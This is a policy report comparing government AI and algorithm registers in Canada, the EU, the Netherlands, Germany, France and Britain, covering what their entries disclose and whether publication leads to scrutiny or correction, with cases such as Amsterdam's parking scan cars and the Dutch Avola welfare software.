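Other records show that a good summary can be useful to the people a tool affects. One covers a tool that rates garages for their risk of breaking the rules on vehicle safety tests, so that inspectors can decide which to visit first. Most garage owners would understand from this roughly how the tool affects them. Another covers the Warm Home Discount, an energy bill rebate that the government issues automatically to households it identifies as eligible. This record is most useful to people who did not receive the rebate, since they took no part in the process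 and may not know that it happened.

### Canada's impact assessments

Canada first required assessments of the effects of automated decisions and added a general list of AI systems later. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board Secretariat introduced in 2019, covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in federal institutions. Before putting such a system into production, officials must complete a long questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results on the government's open data portal.

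The questionnaire produces a score that places the system in one of four impact levels. Officials state, among other things, whether the system will assist a decision-maker or replace one, how serious the effects are and whether they can be reversed. The level determines the safeguards, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision. An outsider can learn a good deal from a completed assessment about how much weight an output carries, which most registers barely cover.

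Few Canadian government tools seem to have a published assessment. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Canadian register, cites a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12, had a publicly available government assessment. The figure comes from a register that researchers at Western University in Ontario compiled themselves, and the directive may not apply to every tool on it, so the true rate of compliance could be higher. Even so, seven years after the directive took effect, Canadians looking for a particular system's assessment will usually not find one.

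### 409 systems in one release

The AI Register that Canada published on 28 November 2025 is much broader. It covers systems that officials were still exploring as well as those in full operation, and the oldest dates from 1994. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat built it from existing government data and asked departments to check the result. This let the Secretariat publish quickly, without waiting for 42 institutions to fill in a new form, but it limited the register to information already recorded for other purposes.

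Each entry has 23 columns, many of which hold the same information in English and French. They cover the system's name, institution, description, main users, stage, developer, supplier, capabilities and data sources. They also record whether the system uses personal information, whether people are told about it, and what results the institution expects.

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa calls the first version of the register "a pretty rough set of data" and a way to start a conversation. The government released it as downloadable files, which suit researchers better than the public. Scassa would like a searchable site like the British one, with the full dataset still available.

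The Canadian register does make some patterns easy to see. Das and colleagues found that institutions had built 43.3% of the systems themselves and obtained 38.1% from outside suppliers. Forty-six systems involved Microsoft. Several departments had adopted or adapted the same chatbot, CANChat, the kind of overlap ministers hoped the register would reveal to officials. A reader of the British register would struggle to produce such figures, because it leaves out the tools civil servants use internally.

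The 42 institutions in Canada's register are about a fifth of the country's more than 200 federal departments and agencies. Many of the others are small and may use no AI. A few institutions, including Statistics Canada and the National Research Council, account for most of the entries.

Das and colleagues could not find Chinook under that name in Canada's register. Canada's immigration department uses the tool to process applications for visitor visas and for study and work permits, and lawyers and researchers have criticised it for years. The department has described Chinook as a spreadsheet-based tool that does not use AI, which may explain its absence, though that distinction may not matter to an applicant whose refusal was processed with it. The British standard covers "algorithmic tools", including statistical models, so a department there would find it harder to leave out a tool because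 of how it works.

### What the Canadian entries leave out

Das and colleagues studied all 409 entries. They counted the answers in fields such as main users and supplier, then sorted the descriptions using a framework for studying algorithms in public agencies, which covers the algorithm, the organisation's procedures, and the discretion of the staff who use it. They also recorded omissions, such as when an institution described a working system without mentioning that it could make mistakes. One researcher sorted the entries first, and the others helped refine the categories. They did not measure how often they agreed or report how many entries mention training, so their percentages for the set fields are more reliable than their claims about what entries "rarely" contain.

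One analysis found that 86.3% of the systems in the Canadian register were for government employees to use. That field records who operates a system, and the people affected can be different, so the figure doesn't show that most Canadian government AI affects only employees. Border officers, for example, use a tool called Fuzzy Search, or SSAName3, to flag high-risk travellers and goods. A benefits agency's claims queue would also count as a system for employees.

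SSAName3 draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. According to its description, the tool indexes, scores and ranks records. The description does not include what an officer does with a high score, which might be one hint among many or might require the officer to stop the traveller. It also omits how often the tool confuses people with similar names, an obvious worry with software that looks for approximate matches.

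Of the five questions, the SSAName3 entry answers the one about the task fairly well and lets a reader work out who is affected. With patience, a reader could also find out whose records the tool searches by looking up the 28 collections, because Canadian institutions must publish descriptions of the personal information they hold. The entry does not cover how much weight the output is given or any excluded uses.

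The entries also seldom explain how institutions train staff, although software for screening security risks or assessing medical evidence requires people who can recognise a wrong result. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as a reliable tool when it should also show the human work the tool depends on.

The entries vary in how much uncertainty they disclose. Some institutions describe a system as a pilot and say that staff are comparing it with the old method, as several did with AI products for legal research. Others describe a finished product. The entry for software that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers says it works "when certain criteria are met", but does not explain what happens with a blurred photograph. Other entries mention only speed and convenience, even for tools that classify or summarise and will sometimes make mistakes.

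Das and colleagues read these gaps as a sign of how officials think about AI, and suggest that the register may give an appearance of accountability without much substance. A simpler explanation for some of the gaps is that the form has no field for error rates, training or discretion. Some institutions disclosed more than the form required. For example, the entry for a border security screening tool states in one sentence that the final decision remains with a human officer. The other institutions could presumably have done the same if the form had asked them to.

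### Depth against coverage

The two registers compare as follows on the five questions:

| Question | British record | Canadian entry |
|---|---|---|
| Product, supplier and contract | Tool, supplier and some procurement information | System and supplier, no contract |
| Task | Short and detailed descriptions | Short description and expected results |
| People affected | Usually clear from the account of the decision | Reader must infer them; the form covers users only |
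| Weight in the decision | Fields on the use of the output and on human review | No field |
| Uses ruled out | Question on what the tool is not for | No field |

Canada's lead in coverage is smaller than the totals of 409 and 125 suggest. About 44% of the Canadian systems were still in development, and most of those would not yet need a record in Britain. Office chatbots and coding assistants would not need one either. If Canada applied the British rules, its register might well be no longer than Britain's.

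Still, Canada's broader register reveals things that Britain's narrower one does not, including some systems that are not yet in use. It also lets outsiders question an institution's judgment that a tool is harmless. A Canadian who reads a short entry on an internal tool can request more information under access-to-information law, or ask why the tool has no impact assessment. In Britain, a department that wrongly decides a tool has no public effect publishes nothing, so the people affected have no entry to object to.

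The long British form is most useful to someone who already has a particular tool in mind. Camden's tenants need to know how the council uses RentSense, and a single line in a list of 409 systems would not help them much. Writing a record of that length for every Canadian system would take about 2,000 hours by the British estimate, or a little more than one person's working year. Most of that time would go on office software that few outsiders want to read about.

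Canada could get much of the benefit of both without writing many new records. Scassa recommends linking each entry to the system's impact assessment, and to its privacy assessment where one exists. Where the government cannot publish an assessment, the entry could at least confirm that officials carried one out, and when. The register would then serve as an index to longer documents about the systems that affect people. If a link were missing, a reader could ask whether the directive applied and why nobody had published the result.

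Scassa also suggests that an official who occasionally uses a chatbot to translate a letter should not need a register entry, but an office that routinely uses one to summarise evidence for a tribunal should, and may also need an impact assessment. This is close to the British distinction between ad hoc use of Copilot and a tool that feeds into decisions.

### The second Canadian version

The Canadian government consulted the public online about its register from January to March 2026. Officials marked the consultation complete in June and promised a "What We Heard" report in the fall, according to *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment C03.3.3*. The report does not seem to have appeared as of early December, so the public does not know what most respondents wanted or whether officials agree.

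A second version that takes account of the responses is due by the end of 2026. In December 2025, the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment C03.3.4* listed it as "Not started", with no challenges anticipated. There seems to have been no public update since, and the deadline is weeks away.

The commitment calls for a register that explains how the AI model was trained and what the government does about quality, accountability, bias, privacy and security, and that includes measures of success. The first version covers little of this. If officials add all of it for every system, they will need much more information from each institution than the existing documents gave them, and may face the delays that held up the British register. Britain is considering changes to its own form. The OECD post reports that British officials are weighing recommendations from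 a review of the standard with CEIMIA, a centre of AI expertise in Montreal.

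## How much registers in the European Union reveal

Britain enforces its register mainly by questioning departments that request funding. Under the European Union's stricter rule, part of the AI Act, public bodies may not use a high-risk AI system that its supplier has failed to register. That rule does not apply until December 2027, so the best evidence of what European registers reveal comes from the Netherlands and Germany, where public bodies already publish records.

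### What goes into the EU database

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the supplier, will have to register it before selling it or putting it into service. A public authority will then have to register its own use before it starts using the system. Private companies that use the same system will not have to register unless they act on an authority's behalf.

The European Commission's consolidated text of Annex VIII lists what each side enters. Set against the five questions, the two forms look like this:

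| Question | Supplier's entry | Authority's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Product, supplier and contract | Trade name, supplier, countries where the system is available | Authority's name and a link to the supplier's entry |
| Task | Intended purpose and the functions the system supports | No field |
| People affected | No field, though the purpose may name them | Perhaps in an assessment summary |
| Weight in the decision | Perhaps in the instructions for use | Perhaps in an assessment summary |
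| Uses ruled out | Perhaps in the instructions for use | No field |

Neither form has a field for the price or the contract number.

Article 49 requires authorities to "register themselves, select the system and register its use", but the form they fill in has no field for what they do with the system. Its five fields cover the authority's name and contact details, those of the person filing, the web address of the supplier's entry, a summary of what the authority's fundamental rights assessment found and, where one was necessary, a summary of its data protection assessment.

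Outsiders will therefore depend on the summary of the rights assessment, and Annex VIII calls only for a summary of "the findings". An authority might describe the process and the people affected, but it could also satisfy the literal wording by writing that it found no serious risk and had trained its staff. The Act also lets an authority rely on an earlier assessment, or on the supplier's, in similar cases, so councils that use the same product could publish nearly identical summaries.

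The supplier's entry includes the instructions for use, which few registers offer. Under Article 13 of the Act, these must state how accurate the system is, which circumstances could make it risky, and how people should oversee it. A lawyer for someone refused housing could compare the instructions with what the council's staff did. Suppliers do not have to file them for police, migration or border systems.

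Some systems will not appear in the public database at all:

- Police, migration and border authorities register in the closed section.
- Safety systems for roads and for water, gas, heating and electricity supplies go into national registers, which Article 49 does not require governments to publish.
- Only regulators and the Commission can read about trials that suppliers register under the Act's rules on real-world testing, unless the supplier agrees to publication.

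The Act's definition of AI also leaves out some simple software. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the Commission's 2025 guidelines list linear and logistic regression, two common statistical methods, as examples of techniques that are not AI. A welfare office could therefore use a regression score to decide whom to investigate without having to register it, though the people investigated would be no better off than if the office had used AI.

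### Why an authority may not use an unregistered system

Article 26 helps enforce the duty to register. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), an authority that finds a supplier has not registered a system must not use it and must inform the supplier or distributor. Neither the American nor the British government makes registration a condition of using a tool.

The rule gives companies that want public customers a commercial reason to register, and it lets public buyers check that they have. A purchasing official can ask for the link to the entry along with the price. Unlike most safeguards on AI, this takes a few minutes and needs no technical knowledge.

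The ban on using unregistered high-risk systems works less well when the supplier has wrongly decided that its product is not high-risk. An official who relies on that judgment won't expect a high-risk entry and has no reason to stop the purchase. The ban concerns the supplier's registration, so an authority that forgets to register its own use breaks a separate duty. Companies that break the deployer rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the Act lets each country decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

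Steptoe also describes a duty that may matter more to the people affected. Authorities and companies must tell individuals when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The notice should include the system's intended purpose, the type of decision, and the right to an explanation. A claimant would not have to search a database for this information, but the actual use would still be vague if the notice copied the supplier's wording.

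### When the purpose stays the same and when it changes

Suppose the supplier of the benefits agency's document service registered it for "analysing documents in the administration of public benefits". The agency could use it to sort claims, a second agency to check medical evidence, and a third to draft refusals. All three would link to the same description, so a reader would learn that three agencies use the product but could not tell from that description which of them ranks people.

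An agency has to disclose much more if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The agency then becomes the system's provider under Article 25, so it must complete the supplier's form as well as the authority's. It has to describe the purpose in its own words, explain what data the system uses and how it works, and file instructions and a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. It is also responsible for the testing and documentation that support the declaration.

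This gives officials a strong reason to argue that their use of a product fell within its original purpose. That is easier to argue if the purpose was broad, so buyers who dislike paperwork may come to prefer vaguely described products. The Commission's draft guidelines would reduce this problem by reading a broad description as including high-risk uses, which would put the supplier under the high-risk rules from the start. They would not give the public a better description of what each agency does.

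Under Article 25, the original supplier must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the supplier clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In 2026 legislators added fines for suppliers that do not cooperate. CERRE wants the EU to clarify how far such duties extend, since a company that sells only low-risk software could have to help a customer comply with the high-risk rules.

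For the claims queue, the exception to the supplier's duty to help may matter more than the duty itself. A supplier that had clearly ruled out high-risk uses would not have to help the agency. The agency might then be unable to produce the documents it needed to register, in which case it could not lawfully run the queue. Blocking the queue would protect claimants better than describing it in a register.

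### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the Act's listed areas from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The delay was a reasonable response, but it also deprived the public of sixteen months of register entries, including entries on systems whose purpose anyone could have described without a technical standard.

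Systems already in use may take longer to appear in registers. Under Article 111, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act will cover older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the new start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. An agency that installs a benefits-scoring system in 2027 may therefore not have to register it until 2030. Authorities' first entries could mostly cover new purchases, so a reader could learn very little from the absence of an older system.

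The amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter but not Section 5, which contains the duty to register (Article 49). Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* records the duty as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. In practice there is probably nothing to register yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk (Section 1) and the ban on using unregistered systems (Section 3).

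The main argument over registration was about systems that suppliers judge not to be high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a supplier can decide that a system in a listed area, such as public benefits, is exempt from the high-risk rules because it poses no significant risk of harm. The system may, for example, perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment that a person then makes. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

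The Act required suppliers to register these exempt systems too, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed ending that requirement. In its answers to common questions, the Commission described the change as "reducing the registration burden" for tasks that are not high-risk, part of a wider effort to cut companies' costs. The argument has some merit, because suppliers would still have had to document their reasoning and regulators could still have asked to see it. Public registration can therefore look like a second layer of paperwork for harmless software.

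Parliament and the member states' governments rejected the proposal to end registration of systems that suppliers judge to be exempt. The recitals of the amending regulation call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The argument for keeping it is that a supplier saves a great deal of work by deciding that its product is exempt, and a regulator can ask for the reasoning only if it knows the product exists. American agencies, which also classify their own systems, have often moved uses out of the top risk category with little explanation. The case for keeping registration seems stronger, especially as a supplier that has already written its assessment can complete the short form in a few minutes.

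Legislators shortened that form by deleting two fields, one for a short summary of why the supplier considered the system exempt and the other for the countries where it was available. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, notes that suppliers must still document the assessment and that national authorities may request it. The public will see which legal condition the supplier relied on, such as "narrow procedural task", but not the reasoning.

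Authorities do not have to register their use of exempt systems. The country field has also been removed, so an entry for an exempt product need not show where it is used. If a supplier decided that its claims-sorting software was exempt because it only prepared files for a human, a claimant could find the software in the database but could not tell from the entry whether it had sorted their claim. Deleting the summary was a poor way to save effort, because it would have taken the supplier only a few sentences, which it had to write for its own files anyway.

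### The database so far

Article 71 makes the Commission responsible for the database and requires the public part to be easy to navigate and machine-readable. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not seem to have opened a live version. Peljto and her co-authors found none when they looked in February.

A prototype of the EU database of high-risk AI systems is online. Its home page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, calls it the official database but also labels it "POC", for proof of concept. The entries appear to be test data. One authority is called "Demo Deployer", and the entry for one system gives the information it uses as "TESTING DATA". The entries are therefore not reliable evidence of what real authorities do, even when they carry the names of real cities.

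The European Commission's prototype gives an idea of what readers might see. Its *Deployments* page lists each use of a product with the authority, area, status and date. Six rows are for a product called "VisionAI 3000", and all six give the area as education and vocational training, although the users include a police department and a border agency. For products that also appear in the visible part of the prototype's list of systems, the area is the same in both places, so the site probably copies it from the supplier's entry. If the live version works this way, a row about a border agency will show what the supplier sells the product for, even if the agency uses it for something else. A text box headed "What do you use this system for?" would fix that.

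### The Dutch register

The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022. It held about 1,500 records when Das and Guha compared registers in 2026. The register covers algorithms as well as AI, so a welfare office could list a regression score there that the EU database would leave out.

Any Dutch public body, including ministries, municipalities and water boards, can publish in the register. The government most wants records of high-risk AI and of other algorithms with a large effect on people, but Dutch law does not appear to compel anyone to publish. Ministers have discussed a statutory duty for years, and as of early December 2026 there is no sign that one has taken effect. In June, Peljto and colleagues counted the Dutch standard among the most developed European register standards and described them all as voluntary. From December 2027 the AI Act will oblige Dutch authorities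 to register new high-risk systems, but in the EU database rather than the Dutch register.

The voluntary approach has left large gaps. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by E. Nieuwenhuizen, which found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that the 70 central government organisations it asked had told it about 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% were in the public register. The register has grown since then, so the share is probably higher now.

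The missing systems may not be a random sample. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued in 2022 that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers mostly covered uncontroversial city services and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They considered the choice of what to include a political act. A city may start with library chatbots because they are easy, but until it adds the rest, its register still gives readers an incomplete picture.

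The Dutch form is good on the questions that matter most to the people affected, with fields for the algorithm's purpose and impact, human intervention, risks, legal basis and supplier. It is weaker on data, as Peljto and colleagues note, because a single text field covers both the data that developers used to train a system and the data that officials put into it. For a purchased system, the authority may know only the second. A standard developed by nine European cities separates the two kinds of data. It also has a field for whether a system describes, diagnoses, predicts or prescribes, which gives readers a rough idea of how directly the system's output leads to a decision.

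### One Dutch record against the five questions

The record on automated parking control in Amsterdam's city register shows how much a short description can reveal about a purchased service. Egis, a French company, carries out parking enforcement for the city.

The record sets out the process in steps:

1. Cars with cameras drive through the city, and software reads the number plates of parked vehicles.
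2. The system checks each plate against the national parking register to see whether the driver has paid or has a permit.
3. If it finds neither, it sends the case to a human inspector.
4. The inspector looks at the images for a special situation, such as somebody unloading a van, and can have the car checked on the spot.
5. If there is no valid payment and no special situation, the driver gets a fine.

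This fully explains the system's task and makes clear that it affects anyone who parks on an Amsterdam street. Readers need the contract to find the price or the terms.

The record is most useful for showing how far the software's output determines the decision. The software can clear a driver on its own, because no inspector looks at a car if the software finds a payment, but it cannot fine anyone without an inspector. A driver who was loading a van when the scan car passed can tell from this that an inspector should have spotted the van in the pictures, and can appeal on that ground. The record does not show how carefully inspectors look, since its description fits an inspector who spends a few seconds on each case as well as one who studies every image.

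The Dutch form has no field for uses that the buyer has ruled out. Camera records of where cars are parked across a city could interest the police or the tax authorities. A driver who wanted to know whether those agencies may search the records would have to look beyond the register, perhaps in the contract or the city's privacy documents.

A benefits agency could describe a claims queue in about as many steps as Amsterdam used for its scan cars, although the cars were easier to describe in one respect because they do one thing.

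### Germany's marketplace

Germany has no national register intended mainly to inform the public. The closest equivalent is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), or MaKI, which the federal government launched in January 2025. The government describes MaKI as a central transparency register for the federal administration, but participation is voluntary, and much of its purpose is to help officials find and reuse each other's systems.

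Peljto and colleagues tested MaKI against a 2025 proposal for a German register, written by A. Lorenz and published by AlgorithmWatch. They turned the proposal's goals into checklists and applied them to what any visitor could see on MaKI and on the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a research and industry platform with 1,305 AI projects. They marked each item "yes", "no", "partially" or "no access", using "no access" for things an outsider cannot check, such as internal security.

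The researchers acknowledge that their method has limits. Every item counts equally, so a missing logo weighs as much as a missing rights assessment. The checklists also leave out anything that Lorenz's proposal missed. The individual findings are therefore more informative than the totals.

Both platforms covered basic facts reasonably well, such as what a system does and which institution is responsible, but they covered risk badly. The research platform published nothing on it, and MaKI gave some systems a risk category without further detail. MaKI also had fields for data protection assessments, but these were blank for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation. Agencies also left fields blank in the American inventories.

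MaKI also had no entries from the Federal Criminal Police Office or the Federal Police, despite credible reports that German law enforcement uses AI. German police forces could publish some of their uses, as the FBI does, though they are not required to.

MaKI is unusual in also listing systems that are not in operation. This is useful because a reader may find out about a system before the government has finished buying or building it. As of May 2026, MaKI described 115 systems in operation and 205 at other stages, from planning to decommissioning. A footnote in the paper puts the operational share at two-thirds, which does not fit these counts.

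Lorenz's proposed register would cover only systems that authorities are using or have used, because she considers those the most relevant to the public. Other researchers want registration before deployment so that citizens can take part early. Their argument is stronger for purchases. Lorenz worries that unfinished projects would crowd out the systems people encounter, but a search filter for each system's stage could easily address this.

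Her proposal would handle changes to entries better than most registers do. It would store every version of an entry with its date, so readers could see what an authority said about a system last year. In the United States, researchers had to reconstruct that history by matching titles. Peljto and colleagues could not tell whether either German platform keeps old versions.

### France's older duty

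In France, a legal duty to publish has not ensured publication. A 2016 law requires public bodies with at least 50 staff to publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use to make decisions about individuals. The requirement covers an algorithm's method as well as its use, and it applies to simple formulas as much as to AI. But the national government left publication to each body, and in November 2024 the Defender of Rights, an independent French watchdog, reported that many were still not meeting their transparency duties. The law has no equivalent of the AI Act's ban, so a French office that publishes nothing can keep using its algorithm.

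## Whether published uses lead to scrutiny or correction

A French office can keep using its algorithm whether or not it obeys the 2016 law. Publishing a use changes something only if somebody reads the entry, objects, and reaches a person or court with the power to act. Critics of registers think this rarely happens, and they worry that a published entry makes a system look as if it has passed a test.

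### The critics' case

Cath and Jansen's *Dutch Comfort* (2021) was a reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had praised the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers soon after they opened. Floridi liked the idea of "normalizing AI as just another public utility" and hoped people could watch AI services and so determine how they behave. Cath and Jansen thought making AI seem normal was the danger. The two registers had only eight entries between them and left out welfare and policing. Residents who browsed them might conclude that all of their city's AI was harmless, which Cath and Jansen called "ethics theater".

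Cath and Jansen pointed out that even an accurate entry could mislead. Amsterdam's register described the city's own experiment with monitoring crowds, but not the police trials of face recognition in the same places, because it covered only the city's systems. The parking entry left out privately operated scanning cars. While Cath and Jansen were revising their paper in 2021, the city also removed two entries from the register's main page without explanation. One was for a system that used gait recognition to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic.

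Cath and Jansen also wanted cities to ask whether they should use AI for a task at all. An entry for a system in use comes too late for that, since the city has already decided.

Later critics have focused on what readers can do with an entry. Peljto and colleagues note that the body running the system usually writes the entry, and no independent party has to verify it. In 2022, British officials considered writing appeal mechanisms into a data protection bill but, according to the Open Government Partnership, found this inappropriate while the transparency standard was still being piloted. The standard was still not ready when ministers introduced a new bill in March 2023. The British template now has a field for describing any right to appeal, but filling it in does not create one.

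The FBI now lists face recognition, and at least one Dutch municipality lists the software that helps decide who gets welfare, although the critics Cath and Jansen thought registers were unlikely ever to include the most sensitive uses. Their argument that residents can look at a register but not intervene has held up better.

### Who reads the records

Defenders of registers reply that public notice is a first step, and that the people who follow up on it are mostly professionals. According to the OECD post on the British standard, openness could have reduced the harm from several past controversies, such as the one over the algorithm that estimated school exam grades in 2020, when the pandemic had closed exam halls.

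That example supports the defenders only in part. English students received their A-level grades on 13 August 2020, and the government abandoned the algorithm's results four days later after protests. The students did not need a register, because they all knew an algorithm had been used and could compare its grade with their teacher's estimate. A benefits claimant in a slow queue has nothing to compare the delay with. The claimant could learn about the sorting from a register entry, but not how it had treated their own claim.

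The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, commissioned research on what people wanted to know about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes the study, which had three rounds of online tasks and group discussions. The 32 people who completed it were chosen for variety and were not a representative sample. They wanted governments to publish everything somewhere, but most expected to look only if they had a problem themselves and otherwise to leave it to journalists and researchers.

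The participants thought letters, signs and local announcements would improve public understanding more than a website would, particularly for risky uses. They most wanted such a notice to tell them what the algorithm does, why the body uses it, and how to ask a question. A government that publishes only a register is therefore writing largely for experts.

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) analysed 33 policy documents and interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands, some from public bodies that publish register entries and others from oversight authorities and campaign groups that might use them. The oversight authorities and campaign groups did not find the registers useful, and the public bodies were selective about what they disclosed. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

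Some expected readers of these disclosures also lack the time and skills to scrutinise them. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) found that local councillors doubted whether they knew enough about AI. Auditors, ombudspersons and the media, who also monitor government AI, had limited capacity and expertise.

Americans have made the most use of these records. Reporters at FedScoop compared versions of the federal inventory, and congressional auditors checked it against agencies' internal lists. But such checks take a lot of work that few charities could do, because the public has to "re-stitch" the records after each new release, as Das and colleagues put it.

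### From a record to a change

A clear case of a register entry leading to a lawsuit or a withdrawal is hard to find in any of the four jurisdictions. Challenges to government AI have usually begun in other ways:

| Use | How outsiders learned about it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Software to predict the behaviour of visa holders (United States, 2017) | A notice to possible suppliers | Press coverage and a letter from experts; the agency dropped the plan |
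| Amazon Rekognition at the FBI (United States, 2023) | An inventory entry | Press coverage; the next inventory had no such entry |
| Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app (United States, 2025) | Leaked emails | A letter from senators and a lawsuit |
| A tool that sorted visa applications by risk (United Kingdom, 2020) | Inspectors' reports and the press | A legal challenge; the Home Office withdrew the tool |
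| Fraud checks on student grants (Netherlands, 2023) | Journalists | A government apology and repayments |
| Chinook, a tool for processing visa applications (Canada, 2021) | Court filings | Criticism from lawyers and researchers; the tool stayed in use |

The first case, which involved a purchase, is the best evidence for disclosure. In June 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) told companies that it wanted automated software to assess, among other things, whether a visa applicant would become a "positively contributing member of society". The Intercept reported on the request that August, and in November 54 computer scientists and other experts wrote to the government that no such software could work reliably. In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that ICE had dropped the machine-learning part of the plan and would hire people to do the work.

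That chain of events was possible because ICE had to describe the task candidly for companies to bid on it, and because it had not yet signed a contract and could easily drop the plan. The plan was also unusually alarming, and 54 experts would not have written a letter about a tender for "document analysis".

By contrast, the FBI's Rekognition entry led to a news story and no visible correction. The entry raised the question of whether the FBI was using the product's face-matching feature, which Amazon had stopped letting police use in 2020. The entry was missing from the next inventory, so the press attention may even have made the Justice Department more reluctant to publish.

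The department's 2025 inventory also drew press coverage. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reported that nine of the FBI's 50 uses were high-impact and that the bureau had not completed the required assessments. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that some descriptions were ambiguous and said it was very hard to tell how good the tools were or who was testing them. The scrutiny seems to have stopped there. Eddington could criticise the entries but apparently had learned too little from them to challenge a particular use.

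The inventory added a useful fact about Mobile Fortify, but only after opposition to the app was under way. The news site 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 from leaked emails. Senators wrote to ICE about it that September, and in January 2026 Illinois and Chicago sued over the government's immigration operations, including the use of the app. Later that month, Wired used the newly published inventory to identify the supplier as NEC.

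ICE's decision to retire its Hurricane Score and its résumé-screening tool by July 2026 is the closest thing to a withdrawal after publication. Both tools had been listed in the public inventory, but the April deadline for applying the minimum safeguards explains the retirements at least as well as public pressure does.

Legislators have asked more about missing records than about published ones. In January 2024 a British MP asked about Red Box, an AI tool for ministers' offices. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister Alex Burghart replied that a few offices were testing it and that the government would consider publishing a record afterwards. In the Dutch lower house, the MP Jesse Six Dijkstra noted in a proposed motion on using algorithms to select people for checks that the national register was still sparsely filled, although the government aimed to complete it by the end of 2025.

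Missing entries in a register can therefore cause a government more trouble than published ones. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since the government made records compulsory that February. Departments published a batch the following month. They may have been planning to anyway, and publishing more records did not improve the tools.

The cases above probably understate the effect of publication in one respect. Officials presumably sometimes abandon a doubtful tool to avoid describing it in public, which leaves nothing for a journalist to find, and nobody can count such decisions from outside.

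### Lists that outsiders compiled

When official registers were almost empty, campaigners and academics made their own. In 2022 a House of Lords committee said it was "virtually impossible to find out where and how" British police and courts were using such technologies. In their *ATRS joint letter* (2024), the Public Law Project, a London legal charity, and other groups quoted the committee and asked ministers to make the transparency standard a legal duty.

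The charity had opened its own Tracking Automated Government register in February 2023 with more than 40 tools, when the official register had about six records. It had found many of the tools through freedom-of-information requests, and it rated how open the government had been about each. The charity has also used such requests to get information that register entries rarely contain. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal analysis that the Department for Work and Pensions had released to the charity. The analysis found that a model for spotting fraud in benefit claims selected people unequally by age, disability, marital status and nationality.

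According to Parallel Parliament, an MP also cited the charity's October 2024 comparison of transparency rules in five jurisdictions and asked whether public bodies should have to explain how and why they reached a decision with the help of AI. The minister Feryal Clark answered on 21 November by describing the records that departments were drafting. A register of such records does not give individuals the explanations the MP had asked about.

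Joanna Redden of Western University led the Canadian counterpart, which lists 303 tools across federal, provincial and local government. Her team published it in 2024, well over a year before the federal government published its own register. Redden had earlier worked on a study of 61 automated systems that governments in several countries had paused or cancelled for reasons including officials' doubts that a system worked, press investigations, protests and court cases. The study appeared in 2022, when there were few registers. It shows that governments were already cancelling systems without register entries, but not that entries are useless.

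One advantage of unofficial lists is that agencies do not choose what goes in them. But their compilers depend on grants and on agencies answering requests, and they can rarely tell when an agency has stopped using a tool. If an official register listed the systems in use, compilers could request error rates and test results without first having to find out which systems exist.

### Experts examine a Dutch welfare entry

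*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a good reader can learn from one entry. The Dutch study examined an unnamed municipality's entry for Avola, software that helps caseworkers judge whether somebody qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The municipality lists it as high risk.

Eight people took part: four municipal staff, two from the office of the municipal ombudsman, who handles complaints about the city, and two from campaign groups. The researchers worked in stages:

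1. They interviewed the municipal staff about the register and Avola.
2. They drew a map of the system and its safeguards, mostly from the register entry, with a few additions from other public documents.
3. Six of the participants marked what was missing or unclear on printed copies of the map, in two three-hour workshops.
4. The researchers merged the six maps and applied a method from industrial safety, which looks for ways in which each safeguard could fail and cause harm.

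The entry was better than most. It covered the data Avola uses, the legal articles behind it, the caseworker's final say and the complaints procedure. The participants still had many questions, including who had taken part in the risk assessments, which version of the software these covered, and what happened to reports of errors. The entry gave only "yes" for each of the two assessments. One member of the ombudsman's staff said the register offered "the illusion of explanatory power".

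The municipality then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but found that nobody had tracked the error rate. Whoever filled in the form wrote that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The researchers described how this could hurt a claimant. Avola might use outdated personal data, and a caseworker who trusted the software might miss the mistake and refuse the claim. If staff then handled each complaint separately, nobody would notice a pattern, and the ombudsman would have no test results to check.

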